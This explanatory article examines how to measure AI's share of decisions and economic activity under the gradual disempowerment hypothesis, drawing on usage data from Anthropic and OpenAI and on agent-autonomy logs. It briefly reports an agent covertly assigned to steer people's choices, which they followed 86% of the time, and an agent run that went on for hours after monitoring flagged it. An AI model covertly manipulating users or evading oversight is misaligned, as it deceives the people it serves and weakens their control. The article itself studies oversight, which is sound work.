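# Measuring AI's share of consequential decisions and economic activity

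## Adoption, delegation and the share of decisions

Measures of AI's share of decisions and economic activity are attempts to track how much of the running of society has passed from people to artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Some come from ordinary economic statistics, such as the share of national income that goes to workers. Others are counts of chatbot conversations in which the software completes a task with little help, benefit claims that no official looks at, or songs that no musician wrote. Much of the interest in these measures comes from the gradual disempowerment hypothesis, which is that many small handovers to AI, each reasonable for the person or firm that makes it, could add up to a lasting loss of human influence over society.

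*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gave the hypothesis its name. It gives two reasons why economies, states and cultures serve human interests tolerably well. The first is that people deliberately steer these systems by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The second is that the systems depend on people. Firms need staff and customers with wages to spend, governments need taxpayers and officials, and even a dictatorship needs soldiers, who might refuse an order. If AI does the same work better or more cheaply, the systems no longer need people, who then have less bargaining power when they vote or strike. The paper draws a historical parallel with rentier states, whose governments live on oil or similar revenue, depend less on citizens' taxes and are less accountable to them.

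Competition drives the process, because a firm that keeps close human oversight may lose to one that drops it. Losses of human influence can also spread from the economy to the state. For example, if automation leaves citizens living on state payments, the state gains leverage over them just as it stops needing their taxes. This can happen without any AI system seeking power or disobeying anyone. The argument rests on incentives and analogy, so measurement is needed to tell whether the process has begun.

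### Why the measure has to be continuous

In *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (Homeland Security Newswire, 2026), Benjamin Boudreaux of RAND, an American policy research institute, warns that the loss of human agency to AI may have no "clear, dramatic moment" and could feel like a convenience while it happens. The early stages might even look like success. *Gradual disempowerment*, a problem profile by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, gives the example of a financial firm whose AI trading systems beat human traders. The firm prospers, and its competitors copy it. National statistics could look healthy too. Kulveit and colleagues describe a "relative disempowerment" in which output grows fast and people stay rich in absolute terms while their part in economic decisions shrinks.

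Waiting for visible harm may therefore mean acting too late. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that in armed forces, small decreases in human control might go unnoticed until people have already ceded authority. It suggests detection methods similar to time-series forecasting and longitudinal studies, which in practice means repeating the same measurement under a fixed definition. Even a clear upward trend in AI's share of decisions would not show at what level human influence becomes critically weak. Kulveit and colleagues list that threshold among the unsolved research questions.

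Their paper also proposes measures for the economy. They would keep the labour share (the part of national income paid for work) but add AI's share of GDP as a category separate from both labour and capital. They would also track the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make, the amount of unsupervised AI spending, and how wealth divides between AI-heavy industries and those that rely on people.

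The cultural metrics include the proportion of widely consumed content created primarily by people rather than AI, the prevalence and depth of relationships between people and AI systems, and changes in how culture passes from one person to another. The paper also calls for tests of whether AI models can move people emotionally, write persuasive prose or create new ideologies, and for closer monitoring of how deployed systems influence their users.

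For politics, Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring the complexity of legislation, as a rough proxy for whether people can understand it; the role of AI in legal processes, policy formation and the security apparatus; and how effectively traditional democratic mechanisms influence outcomes. They want similar metrics for narrower systems such as research and education. They also want early-warning indicators for feedback between domains, with attention to lobbying and financial regulation, through which power in one system turns into power in another.

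These entries measure different things. The share of content that AI created measures use, while the fraction of corporate decisions comes closer to measuring a transfer of authority. Tests of persuasive writing measure what a model could do, whether or not anyone lets it. Only the effectiveness of democratic mechanisms concerns human influence itself, and it is probably the hardest to quantify. The paper concedes that much of the list lacks external reference points. An index of human influence can't be checked against a society where the amount of influence is known, in the way that a thermometer can be checked against boiling water.

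### Adoption, delegation and disempowerment

These numbers are hard to interpret without distinguishing adoption, delegation and disempowerment. Adoption is the use of AI by a person or organisation for any purpose. Delegation is letting an AI system's output settle a choice that a person would otherwise have made. Disempowerment is a loss of people's ability to shape outcomes that matter to them. A translator who checks her spelling with AI has adopted it. If she sends the client an AI draft without reading it, she has delegated the wording. She is disempowered only if she can no longer shape an outcome that matters to her, perhaps because clients no longer pay people to choose the wording.

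Many proposed indicators blur these differences. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a forum post, criticizes adoption metrics for not separating empowering uses of AI from disempowering ones. It gives the example of everyone writing all their code with AI, which many people would call a gain, perhaps rightly. The post suggests supplementing such metrics with interviews of people who use AI in a given way. Researchers also dispute whether delegation is a loss. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) points out that AI advice can improve poor decisions and reach people who cannot afford a professional, so its effect depends on the baseline and on whose outcomes are compared. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines how people use AI models in practice, likewise holds that deferring to a system is not inherently a problem.

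Adoption can still matter to the larger hypothesis. *Who's in Charge?* argues that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI systems working alone. If such teams outcompete others because they are more efficient, but their output drifts from what their human members value, important work could become less aligned with human values even while people still take part in all of it.

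*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a usable definition of society-wide disempowerment. It describes effective human agency as the practical ability, through suitable institutions, to shape consequential objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. It places this agency on a scale from 0 to 1, but notes that any score involves judgments about which forms of influence matter and whose interests count. Under this definition, disempowerment is permanent only when people have lost both this influence and every realistic means of restoring it, so a society could delegate a great deal to AI without meeting either condition.

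Delegation itself comes in degrees. A November 2026 article in the trade publication Chief Talent Officer lays out four steps for decisions about staff:

- **Assist:** AI helps a person do the work, for example by drafting a job description.
- **Inform:** AI supplies analysis that the person weighs, such as an account of the skills a team lacks.
- **Recommend:** AI proposes an action or a ranking, such as a shortlist.
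- **Determine:** the output takes effect unless someone steps in, as with an automatic rejection.

The article describes this as a management framework, not a validated instrument. Its most useful observation is that a tool can move along the scale, from informing decisions to determining them, without anyone approving the change. A screening tool starts by summarising résumés and later ranks them. Then someone sets a cutoff because the volume is overwhelming, and recruiters see only the top quarter. Eventually the cutoff triggers rejection emails. Staff make these changes one setting at a time, and at every stage an adoption survey would record only that the company uses AI in hiring.

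### The decision share

A measure that registers this movement has to count decisions. The decision share is the number of decisions settled by AI divided by all decisions of the same kind, and its general form is a weighted average:

D = Σ(w × a) / Σw

The sums run over every decision in the group. For each decision, *a* is the degree of delegation, from 0 if a person settles it to 1 if an AI output does, and *w* is the weight of its consequences. If all the weights are equal and every *a* is 0 or 1, D is the percentage of decisions settled by AI outputs.

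On the scale for *a*, assisting is near 0 and determining is at or near 1. Recommendations are harder to place. Their value depends on how often a different recommendation would have led to a different outcome, which an experiment can test. The rate at which people accept recommendations is a poor guide, because a manager who examines a sound recommendation and agrees with it has delegated nothing. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, cites a trial in which an AI agent (a system with tools that let it act) was covertly assigned to favour one option. The human participants chose that option 86% of the time. To turn this into a value for *a*, one would still have to allow for how often they would have chosen it anyway.

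AI's share also depends on what counts as a decision. In a hypothetical case, also from Chief Talent Officer, 600 people apply for a job, an AI tool removes 450 of them, and a manager chooses one of the remaining 150. If the unit is the appointment, the manager made the only decision, so AI's share is 0%. If the unit is the applicant's case, AI settled 450 of 600, or 75%. Both figures are correct, but the second better indicates who controls an applicant's chances. It rises further if the tool's ranking also influences how the manager judges the other 150. If those cases have an *a* of 0.2, the share becomes (450 + 30) / 600, or 80%. None of these figures shows how many of the 450 a human recruiter would also have rejected.

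Weights can move the result even more. Suppose, again hypothetically, that AI settles 990 trivial decisions in an organisation and people settle 10 major ones. By count, AI's share is 99%. If each major decision weighs 1,000 times as much as a trivial one, the share is 990 / 10,990, or 9%. At a weight of 100, it is just under half. The same organisation can look almost fully automated or mostly under human control, depending on the weight someone chooses. The weight also affects how much the share changes over time. If AI takes over one of the ten major decisions, its share by count rises from 99% to 99.1%, while its share at a weight of 1,000 doubles to 18%.

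These weights have no natural source. They could reasonably be based on the money at stake, the number of people affected or the difficulty of reversing a mistake, but these measures will often give different results. Pistillo and colleagues avoid the problem for AI companies by asking each company to list the consequential decisions it reserves for people, such as approving a large training run or deploying a model, and to report every case in which an AI agent made one anyway. In the formula, this gives listed decisions a weight of 1 and all others a weight of 0. The method is practical and hard to manipulate, but it leaves out the small decisions whose cumulative effect is the focus of the gradual disempowerment hypothesis.

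Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) comes close to measuring a decision share. Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, analysed about 400,000 interactive sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, from October 2025 to April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session, sorted them into planning (what to do) and execution (how to do it), and attributed each to Claude or the user. On average, Claude made about 30% of the planning decisions and 80% of the execution decisions, and users made the rest. A combined share would depend on the number of each type and how they are weighted. If a session had 5 planning and 20 execution decisions, Claude's share would be 70% with equal weights, but 44% if each planning decision counted ten times as much. These figures depend on an AI model's reading of the transcripts, both for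 what counts as a decision and for who made it. The sample also excludes non-interactive use, where people presumably decide less along the way.

The denominator can also mislead because AI creates new decisions as well as taking over existing ones. If people go on making the same 100 choices a week and software adds 900 that nobody made before, AI's share reaches 90% without any delegation in the strict sense. Pistillo and colleagues give an extreme case from mathematics, in which OpenAI ran around 10,000 agents for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem. The agents produced text that would take one person roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to read full-time. Any ratio of AI activity to human activity at such a company will be enormous, but readers can learn little from it about who chose the problem.

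An average over a whole organisation also doesn't show how AI-led work is spread across projects. Anthropic estimated that in August 2026 Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development, meaning that it did most of a task from a high-level request while people supervised and approved the output. Claude could reach that figure by leading about a quarter of the tasks in every project, or by leading every task in a quarter of the projects and hardly any elsewhere. In the second case, whole lines of research would already run with people only supervising. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to report each category of task separately and to flag any line of research in which AI leads every task.

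### Three questions for every indicator

Better units and weights improve a decision share, but it still does not measure human influence. Three further questions help assess that influence, and they apply to any indicator of AI's role.

Whether a person could have changed the outcome depends on more than formal authority. In the hiring example, it depends on whether the manager can search the 450 discarded files and restore one. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns of arrangements in which people keep nominal authority but lack meaningful control, and serve mainly to absorb the blame when something goes wrong. Time also matters. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which monitoring software flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours before someone stopped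 it.

The power to intervene is worth little to someone who cannot tell when to use it. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* compares this to holding a remote control for the universe with no labels on the buttons. Boudreaux calls one version of the problem agenda control, in which AI casts no vote but shapes the options people see, and nobody notices the options it left out. Job applicants discarded by an automated tool are an example, because they appear in no one's queue. Chief Talent Officer cites a 2022 survey by SHRM, an association of personnel managers, in which 19% of organisations with automated hiring tools said they had overlooked or excluded qualified people. The figure leaves out organisations that did so without finding out.

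Whether the delegation can be withdrawn bears most directly on whether a loss would last. 80,000 Hours imagines a corporate board that tries to change course against the advice of its AI systems and watches the share price collapse, because the systems had the better strategy. The board keeps its legal power but finds it too expensive to use. A lack of skilled people can also make delegation hard to reverse. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and workers to stop investing in abilities that they believe AI will soon replace, well before it does. An organisation could test how easily it can withdraw delegation by running a process without AI for a week and recording the delay and the cost. Two firms that each leave 75% of applicants' cases to software might get very different results if one can return the files to its recruiters by changing a setting and the other has let its recruiters go.

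## What AI companies' usage data show about automated work

Calculating AI's share of decisions requires a record of who made each one. The largest similar records are probably the logs AI companies keep of what people ask their models to do. Anthropic has published statistics from its logs since February 2025 as the Anthropic Economic Index, most recently in June 2026. That same month, OpenAI researchers released a study of Codex, an agent that began as a coding tool and now does other office work too. Both sources contain signs that people hand over larger pieces of work than they used to. It is much harder to tell from them what share of the economy, or of its decisions, this work represents.

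### From a conversation to a percentage

Suppose a property manager asks Claude to write to her tenants about a rent increase, gets the letter after one request, and copies it into an email. Her conversation affects the index only if it is sampled. For the March 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled 1 million conversations from the week of 5 to 12 February. They came from Claude.ai, the consumer website, and from the API (application programming interface), through which other companies' software sends requests to Claude. The first edition covered only the Free and Pro plans, as eWeek's *Understanding AI’s Impact on the Economy* points out, and nobody could verify whether those users were working.

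Anthropic's researchers study usage through a system called Clio, in which Claude reads the transcripts and answers set questions about them. The researchers see the answers only in aggregate. One question is which work task the conversation matches. Claude chooses from O*NET, a US government database that describes occupations through about 20,000 tasks, such as modifying software to correct errors. Empirical Economics of AI, a collection of research summaries, describes the matching as hierarchical, meaning that Claude narrows down the list in stages. The matched task may have little to do with the user's job. When Anthropic surveyed its users in 2026, managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions, presumably because managers mostly use Claude for other things.

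Claude also sorts each conversation into one of five interaction types. Two count as automated use. In a directive conversation, the user sets a task, such as "translate this document", and Claude completes it with minimal back-and-forth. In a feedback loop, the user gives brief corrections, such as asking for a more casual version of an email Claude has edited. The other three count as augmented use: task iteration, in which the user and Claude develop something together; learning, in which the user wants an explanation; and validation, in which the user wants feedback on existing work. The automated share is the fraction of sampled conversations that are directive or feedback loops.

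The property manager's conversation is directive, so it counts as automated. If she had asked Claude to soften the second paragraph, it might have become a feedback loop, which is also automated, or task iteration, which is not. The difference between these two categories is slight, but it affects the total. In November 2025, directive conversations made up 32% of use on Claude.ai and all automated use made up 45%, which leaves about 13% for feedback loops. Counting feedback loops as collaboration would lower the automated share to 32%.

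### The automated share since 2025

The balance between automated and augmented use on Claude.ai has moved back and forth. The Claude.ai figures below come from the January 2026 edition, in which Anthropic (2026) reviewed the first year of data. The automated and augmented shares for August were calculated by subtraction, using the changes given in that edition. Inc. Russia, a business news site, reported the API figure from the September 2025 edition, the first to cover API customers.

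| Month of data | Claude.ai, automated | Claude.ai, augmented | Claude.ai, directive only | API, automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 41% | 56% | 27% | not covered |
| August 2025 | 49% | 47% | 39% | 77% |
| November 2025 | 45% | 52% | 32% | still the majority |

The automated and augmented shares add up to about 97% because some conversations fit neither group. The first edition put every conversation in one group or the other, with 43% automated and 57% augmented. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) compares the November augmented share of 52% with the first edition's 57%, which slightly overstates the decline in augmented use because the two editions classify conversations differently.

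From January to August 2025, the automated share rose by about 8 percentage points. Directive use, in which Claude completes a task with little further input, rose by 12 points, so feedback loops, the other part of the automated share, must have fallen by about 4. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, said at the time that it was unclear whether the models had become more capable or people had come to trust them more. Three months later, the directive share had fallen by 7 points. Anthropic suggested that new features, such as file creation and a memory that persists between conversations, had encouraged people to work with Claude more collaboratively. It still saw an underlying trend towards automation because the November share was higher than January's.

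The API share is much higher because many API requests come from a program, such as one that sorts incoming support messages, with no person there to reply. The 77% reflects how developers use the API. It doesn't measure whether an employee of the customer's company later checks the output.

In February 2026 the augmented share on Claude.ai rose slightly again, and the automated share of API use fell sharply. The main text of the June 2026 edition gives no overall automated share. So much else has changed since August 2025 that the series is doubtful evidence that people are handing over less.

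One problem is that programmers have been moving from Claude.ai to Claude Code, which sends its requests through the API and by February accounted for a large part of the API sample. Claude Code splits a job into smaller calls, and Claude labels each call as a separate task, so one afternoon of programming can appear in the data many times.

When coding jobs move from chat to the API, the automated share can fall in both places even as it rises overall. In a hypothetical example, chat has 100 jobs, of which 50 are automated, and the API has 100, of which 77 are. Twenty coding jobs then move from chat to the API. Twelve of them were automated before the move and 14 are afterwards. The automated share falls from 50% to 47.5% in chat (38 of 80) and from 77% to about 76% in the API (91 of 120), but across all 200 jobs it rises from 63.5% to 64.5%. Readers can't rule out a similar effect by comparing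 the two published series.

The mix of users also changed. Sign-ups increased around February 2026 and brought in more casual users. Over the same three months, coursework fell from 19% of Claude.ai conversations to 12%, partly because some students were on holiday during the sample week. Anthropic found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier were much less likely than newer users to use Claude in a directive way, contrary to its earlier guess that experienced users would automate more. An influx of beginners could therefore raise the automated share even if no individual changed their habits.

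A seven-day sample can't fully show how usage varies with the calendar. Anthropic began sampling continuously for the June 2026 edition and found that personal use rises from about 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. (Cowork is Anthropic's agent for general office work.) On 14 April, just before the US filing deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Continuous sampling should make later editions steadier, but it is another break in comparability with earlier ones. Reporting chat and Cowork together is also a break, because it combines a conversational product and an agent in one category.

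Finally, the models changed. The release notes for Anthropic's public dataset (Anthropic, 2025) list Claude 3.7 Sonnet for March 2025, Sonnet 4 for September 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 for January 2026. A more capable model can complete in one attempt a task that used to take several corrections, which would turn augmented conversations into directive ones even if users wanted the same things.

### How much Claude decides

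Sorting conversations into automated and augmented use is also a crude way to measure who makes the choices. Anthropic gives translation as an example of automated use, yet the original text determines most of the result. In the June 2026 edition, Anthropic used a different measure, in which a classifier rated Claude's decision-making autonomy in each conversation from 1 ("none") to 5 ("extreme"). Translations and calculations scored lowest. Apps, websites, games and presentations scored high because Claude has to choose among many possible versions.

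The autonomy scale is a closer measure of delegation than the automated share, and the two do not always move together. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the augmented share on Claude.ai rose, which looks like less delegation, but the average autonomy that users gave Claude there also rose.

Conversations in Claude Code scored on average 0.37 points higher than those in chat and Cowork, and they scored higher for 26 of the 31 kinds of output compared. Anthropic attributes about a third of the gap to people asking Claude Code for kinds of output that leave more open, and the other two thirds, or about 0.25 points, to people delegating the same tasks further. For example, the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one took a single human prompt.

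Claude Code sessions also tend to run on stronger models. Opus, then the most capable class, served 54% of them, against 10% of chat and Cowork conversations. When Anthropic compared only conversations with the mid-range Sonnet models, the gap shrank to 0.26 points. Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model. That is plausible, but people who choose a programmer's tool may be more willing to delegate in any product, and comparing products can't separate that willingness from the product's own effect. If Anthropic is right, a company could increase delegation by moving its staff from a chat window to an agent, without changing their tasks or the underlying model.

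The size of the gap is hard to interpret because the scale has no natural unit, and a step from 1 to 2 need not represent the same amount of discretion as a step from 4 to 5. The average is evidence that people delegate more in Claude Code, but it doesn't measure how many more decisions Claude makes there. Anthropic's separate count of planning and execution decisions in Claude Code comes closer to measuring this. A single prompt can also mislead, since it may contain a page of detailed instructions.

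### Why heavy delegators are optimistic

Anthropic also asked users how they expected AI to affect six aspects of their working lives: pay, job security, the ability to find a new job, meaning, autonomy and human interaction. It linked the answers of about 9,700 people to as many as 20 sessions each from mid-May to early June 2026. People with a higher share of automated sessions were more likely to expect a positive effect on all six over the next year. The relationship was strongest for pay and finding a new job. They were also more likely to believe that AI was making their skills more valuable.

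Enthusiasm for AI could explain both the delegation and the optimism. Anthropic controlled for how long each person had used Claude.ai, on the theory that enthusiasts signed up early, and the estimates barely changed. But this is a rough measure of enthusiasm, and Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot rule out selection effects.

A second selection problem is that the respondents don't represent workers in general. The analysis left out anyone with fewer than five sessions in the period, so it misses people who gave up on Claude, and probably many who had no more use for it after losing work to AI. Computing and mathematical occupations made up roughly 30% of respondents, against 4% of US employment. Only 12% of respondents were women, and their automated share was 7.3 percentage points lower than that of men in similar occupations.

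The gradual disempowerment hypothesis assumes that each handover makes sense for the person who makes it, so it would not count against the hypothesis if delegation does improve people's prospects. Someone who delegates early can gain an advantage over colleagues while the occupation loses bargaining power. The respondents seem to have had some sense of this, as they worried more about other people's jobs than their own. Over a third thought a junior colleague had a more than 60% chance of losing their job within a year.

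The survey offers some evidence on whether people could take back delegated work. Heavy delegators reported learning as much from AI as everyone else, which seems to contradict the fear that people forget how to do the work they delegate. However, Anthropic notes that these are self-assessments and that skills can erode even while people report learning more. Testing the same workers without AI would provide better evidence.

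### OpenAI's Codex study

In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) calculated what percentage of the output tokens (the small units of text that a model generates) people produced with ChatGPT and Codex came from Codex. They calculated it for personal accounts, for organisations' accounts and for OpenAI's own staff, over the 28 days to 11 June 2026.

| Group | Active users who used Codex | Output tokens from Codex |
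|---|---|---|
| Individuals | under 1% | 16.5% |
| Organisations | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI staff | almost all | 99.8% |

The two columns differ so much because agents generate a lot of text and a small number of people use them heavily. The same gap appears within single occupations. For the average engineer on an organisation's account, Codex produced 26.8% of output tokens, but its share was 88.3% when all such engineers' tokens were pooled. Among legal staff, the figures were 1.9% and 17.6%.

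For example, if nine engineers each generate 10,000 tokens, all with ChatGPT, and a tenth generates 900,000 with Codex, the average engineer's Codex share is 10%, because nine people are at zero and one is at 100%. The pooled share is 91% (900,000 of 990,000 tokens). The average is the better measure of how widely people have adopted agents, while the pooled share better measures where the computing goes. Readers who saw only the pooled share might conclude that most engineers had already changed the way they work.

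Codex use is also an imperfect measure of delegation. About 60% of turns in Codex used an external tool, compared with 22% in ChatGPT, so some people hold ordinary conversations with Codex and others give ChatGPT tasks. Johnston and colleagues caution that tool use is itself only a rough sign of how independently a system acts.

To find out whether people were asking for bigger tasks, the researchers had GPT-5 mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, estimate how long an experienced person would need for each request without AI. The share of individual users who sent at least one request estimated at eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. For requests estimated at an hour or more, the share rose from 35.4% to 70.2%. To check the method, the researchers also had the model estimate times for 1,000 competitive programming problems. These estimates had a correlation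 of 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest human solvers, so they can distinguish large tasks from small ones but are less reliable on the exact hours.

Part of the increase may come from people using Codex more often. If one request in 100 is that large, someone who sends 10 requests a month has about a 10% chance of sending at least one large request that month, and someone who sends 50 has about a 40% chance. The model also estimated the size of each request, and its estimate would be the same if Codex failed at the task or the user threw the result away.

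OpenAI's staff changed how they used AI within months. The legal and recruiting departments produced almost none of their tokens with Codex in January 2026, about 20% by early April, and roughly 75% within another month. In June, the median employee had Codex running for 2.5 hours a day. Employees at the 99th percentile had about 71 hours of agent activity a day, which requires several agents working at once. Nearly 29% of staff ran five or more agents at the same time at some point during one week.

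These employees can use agents without limits, are trained to use them and work for the company that makes them. Johnston and colleagues say that the employees are not representative of the typical organisation, and present their usage as an example of what agent use may look like when there are few barriers. It is hard to know whether other firms will follow. A law firm, for example, has to pay for its tokens and answer to clients for mistakes, and these constraints will probably change more slowly than the software.

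### From a share of use to a share of work

The 99.8% is a share of only the text from two OpenAI products, so it doesn't measure how much of OpenAI's work AI does. It excludes whatever staff write, say or decide without those products, and would be the same whether AI did a tenth of the company's work or nearly all of it. The Economic Index has a similar limit, since its denominator is conversations with Claude, many of which are not about work. In February 2026, 42% of conversations on Claude.ai were personal and another 12% were coursework.

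Calculating AI's decision share from usage data requires multiplying three quantities: the share of tasks for which people use AI, the share of that use which is automated, and the share of automated outputs that take effect unexamined. Suppose an office uses Claude for 10% of its tasks, 45% of that use is automated, and a third of the automated outputs take effect unexamined. AI's decision share is then 0.10 × 0.45 × 0.33, or about 1.5% of the office's tasks. If the office instead uses Claude for 60% of its tasks and 90% of the automated outputs take effect unexamined, the share is about 24%. The index supplies only the automated share of use, which is 45% in both cases.

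Tokens and conversations are also poor units of work. A conversation about a haiku counts as much as one about a merger. Token counts reflect the length of an output, and a decision can be as short as the word "yes". Anthropic found that conversations about better-paid work tend to use more tokens, but with large exceptions. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, yet conversations about pharmacists' tasks use about a twentieth as many tokens. At OpenAI, the median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, but the amount of legal work done is unlikely to have grown as much.

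Hours are a more familiar unit, but they don't measure output. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) reported in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026 the hours of interactive AI agents at Anthropic exceeded those of employees by 6 to 1. According to Diario TI's *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales*, the researchers assumed a 40-hour week for each person and added up the running time of all agents and their subagents, leaving out waits of more than 30 minutes. Five agents working side by side for an hour thus count as five hours, whatever they achieve, so the ratio does not mean that agents did six times as much work as people.

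Economic statistics have so far shown nothing as dramatic. Fortune (2026) reported in July that McCrory, after reviewing 18 months of Anthropic's own research, saw no significant impact of AI on the US labour market, where unemployment stood at 4.2%. Usage can grow before its effects appear, and chat logs miss some effects, such as a company's decision not to advertise a job. When Anthropic interviewed people at 58 companies that use Claude, they described few layoffs but reduced hiring.

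### What the logs cannot record

Each company's data cover only its own customers. Computing and mathematical tasks make up about a third of conversations on Claude.ai, far more than their share of the economy, so the index is most informative about programmers. If a programmer moves her automated work from Claude Code to Codex, Anthropic's data will show less automation and OpenAI's will show more, even though she delegates as much as before. Combining the two sources would not solve this, because one counts conversations by type and the other counts tokens by product.

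A more serious limitation is that transcripts don't show what users do after the conversation ends. The property manager may have read her letter closely and corrected the date of the increase before she sent it, or she may not have looked at it at all. The transcript is identical in both cases, and the index counts both as automated use. The index can also err in the other direction. Someone who spends 13 rounds polishing a business plan with Claude may have accepted its central recommendation in the first round, but the index counts this as augmented use.

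Wilmers and colleagues calculated that even non-technical employees at Anthropic would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Some of that text is surely not worth reading, and employees have responded by building tools to monitor their agents. Still, it seems unlikely that people read all of it, and as agents generate more text, it becomes less safe to assume that a person examined any particular piece. However, people are often the slowest part of the process. About 80% of the elapsed time in interactive sessions was spent waiting for someone's next instruction.

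The companies' own models assign the labels, and modest errors can produce changes as large as those in the published series. If the true automated share is 45%, and a classifier correctly labels 90% of automated conversations but also labels 10% of the others as automated, the measured share will be 46%. If a new version wrongly labels 15% of the others as automated, the measured share will rise to 49% even though nobody has changed their behaviour. The whole fall from August to November 2025 was 4 points. Running the old and new classifiers on the same month's conversations would separate changes in the classifier from changes in use. Anthropic had people check a sample of the labels for its first edition, but each change of model or product needs a new check. The company expects the problem to grow as AI systems exchange more messages with each other, perhaps in ways that simple classifiers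 cannot interpret.

Outsiders can do little to test these findings because the transcripts are private. OpenAI employees and two paid contractors wrote the Codex study, and OpenAI and Anthropic both sell the products whose use they measure. In a recent pilot, Anthropic let three outside research groups design their own studies of Claude usage. The groups received only aggregate results from Anthropic's analysis tool, so they could not check its labels against the conversations.

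## How much AI agents do without approval

Unlike chat transcripts, agent logs can show which actions an agent took after a request and sometimes whether a person approved them first. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) uses such logs to estimate how much independence people give agents.

The study draws on two sources, Claude Code and the public API. Claude Code is Anthropic's own product, so the researchers could follow whole sessions, but people use it overwhelmingly for programming. The public API carries traffic from thousands of customers in many fields, but the researchers could examine only single tool calls (individual uses of a tool, such as editing a file or sending a message) because they couldn't reliably link calls from the same job.

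### Time between human inputs

Anthropic measured the length of each Claude Code turn, from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes around the start of October 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It declined somewhat after mid-January, when many new users were arriving.

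Nearly every percentile of turn length below the 99th stayed roughly stable, so the near-doubling applies to only a very small share of Claude Code turns. Those turns still matter disproportionately, because one 45-minute turn lasts as long as 60 median turns and gives the agent time to make many more unsupervised choices.

However, turn length is only a rough guide to how much Claude decides. A turn can be long because a test program runs slowly, and turns can get shorter without Claude handing any decisions back to a person. For example, Anthropic had just released a mode that generates output 2.5 times as fast, which could cut a 45-minute turn to as little as 18 minutes without changing any of Claude's choices.

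The increase was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic infers from this that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements contributed to the increase, and that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. These inferences are plausible, but the smoothness is weak evidence for them, because people don't all switch to a new model on the same day and the published curve is a seven-day average, which would flatten a jump further.

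Anthropic also cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic acknowledges that this figure isn't directly comparable to turn length. It measures how long a person would take, and Claude might need far less time.

### More automatic approval and more interruptions

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch this off. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about 10 sessions.

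Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users oversee Claude. New users check each step in advance and so rarely need to stop Claude midway, while experienced users let it run and intervene when something goes wrong. This could well be an improvement, because someone who has to approve hundreds of small steps may start approving them without reading, and would do better to save their attention for the steps that matter.

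The two averages don't establish that this is happening, though. In a group of 100 experienced users who all use Claude Code equally often, 40 might always approve automatically and never interrupt, while the other 60 approve every step by hand and interrupt 15% of turns. The group would have an automatic approval rate of 40% and an interruption rate of 9%, much as in Anthropic's data, yet 40 people would exercise no oversight while Claude was working. The interruption rate within automatically approved sessions would distinguish this group from one in which people who approve automatically also watch and intervene.

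People also interrupt for reasons that have little to do with oversight. When Claude classified a sample of 500,000 interruptions, it found that users were most often (32%) supplying missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone.

The effect of experience is hard to separate from differences between users. The curves cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to delegate from the start. Tracking the same people from their first session would show how much of the difference comes from growing trust.

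Among Anthropic's own staff, human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic treats this drop in interventions as a good sign, and also treats more interruptions by its customers as one. Both readings may be right, but a count of interventions means little unless the number needed is also known. A seeded-error test, which plants known mistakes and counts how many of them people catch, could supply that number.

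Human control in Claude Code also depends on when Claude stops to ask. Claude stops for clarification more often than people interrupt it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The most common reason, at 35% of stops, is to offer the user a choice between approaches. The user then chooses from options that Claude drew up, which leaves room for the agenda control that Boudreaux describes. Anthropic concedes that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

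Interrupting an agent cannot replace prior approval when an action is irreversible. For example, interrupting an agent a second after it sends an email is too late to prevent a mistake that a person could have caught by reading the email first. This matters less in programming than it would in a bank or a hospital, because people can usually test code and discard it before release.

### Risk and reversibility

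To study a wider range of work, Anthropic took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API. Claude scored each call from 1 to 10 on risk (the harm that could follow if something went wrong) and autonomy (how independently the agent seemed to be acting). The researchers then grouped similar calls and averaged the scores in each group.

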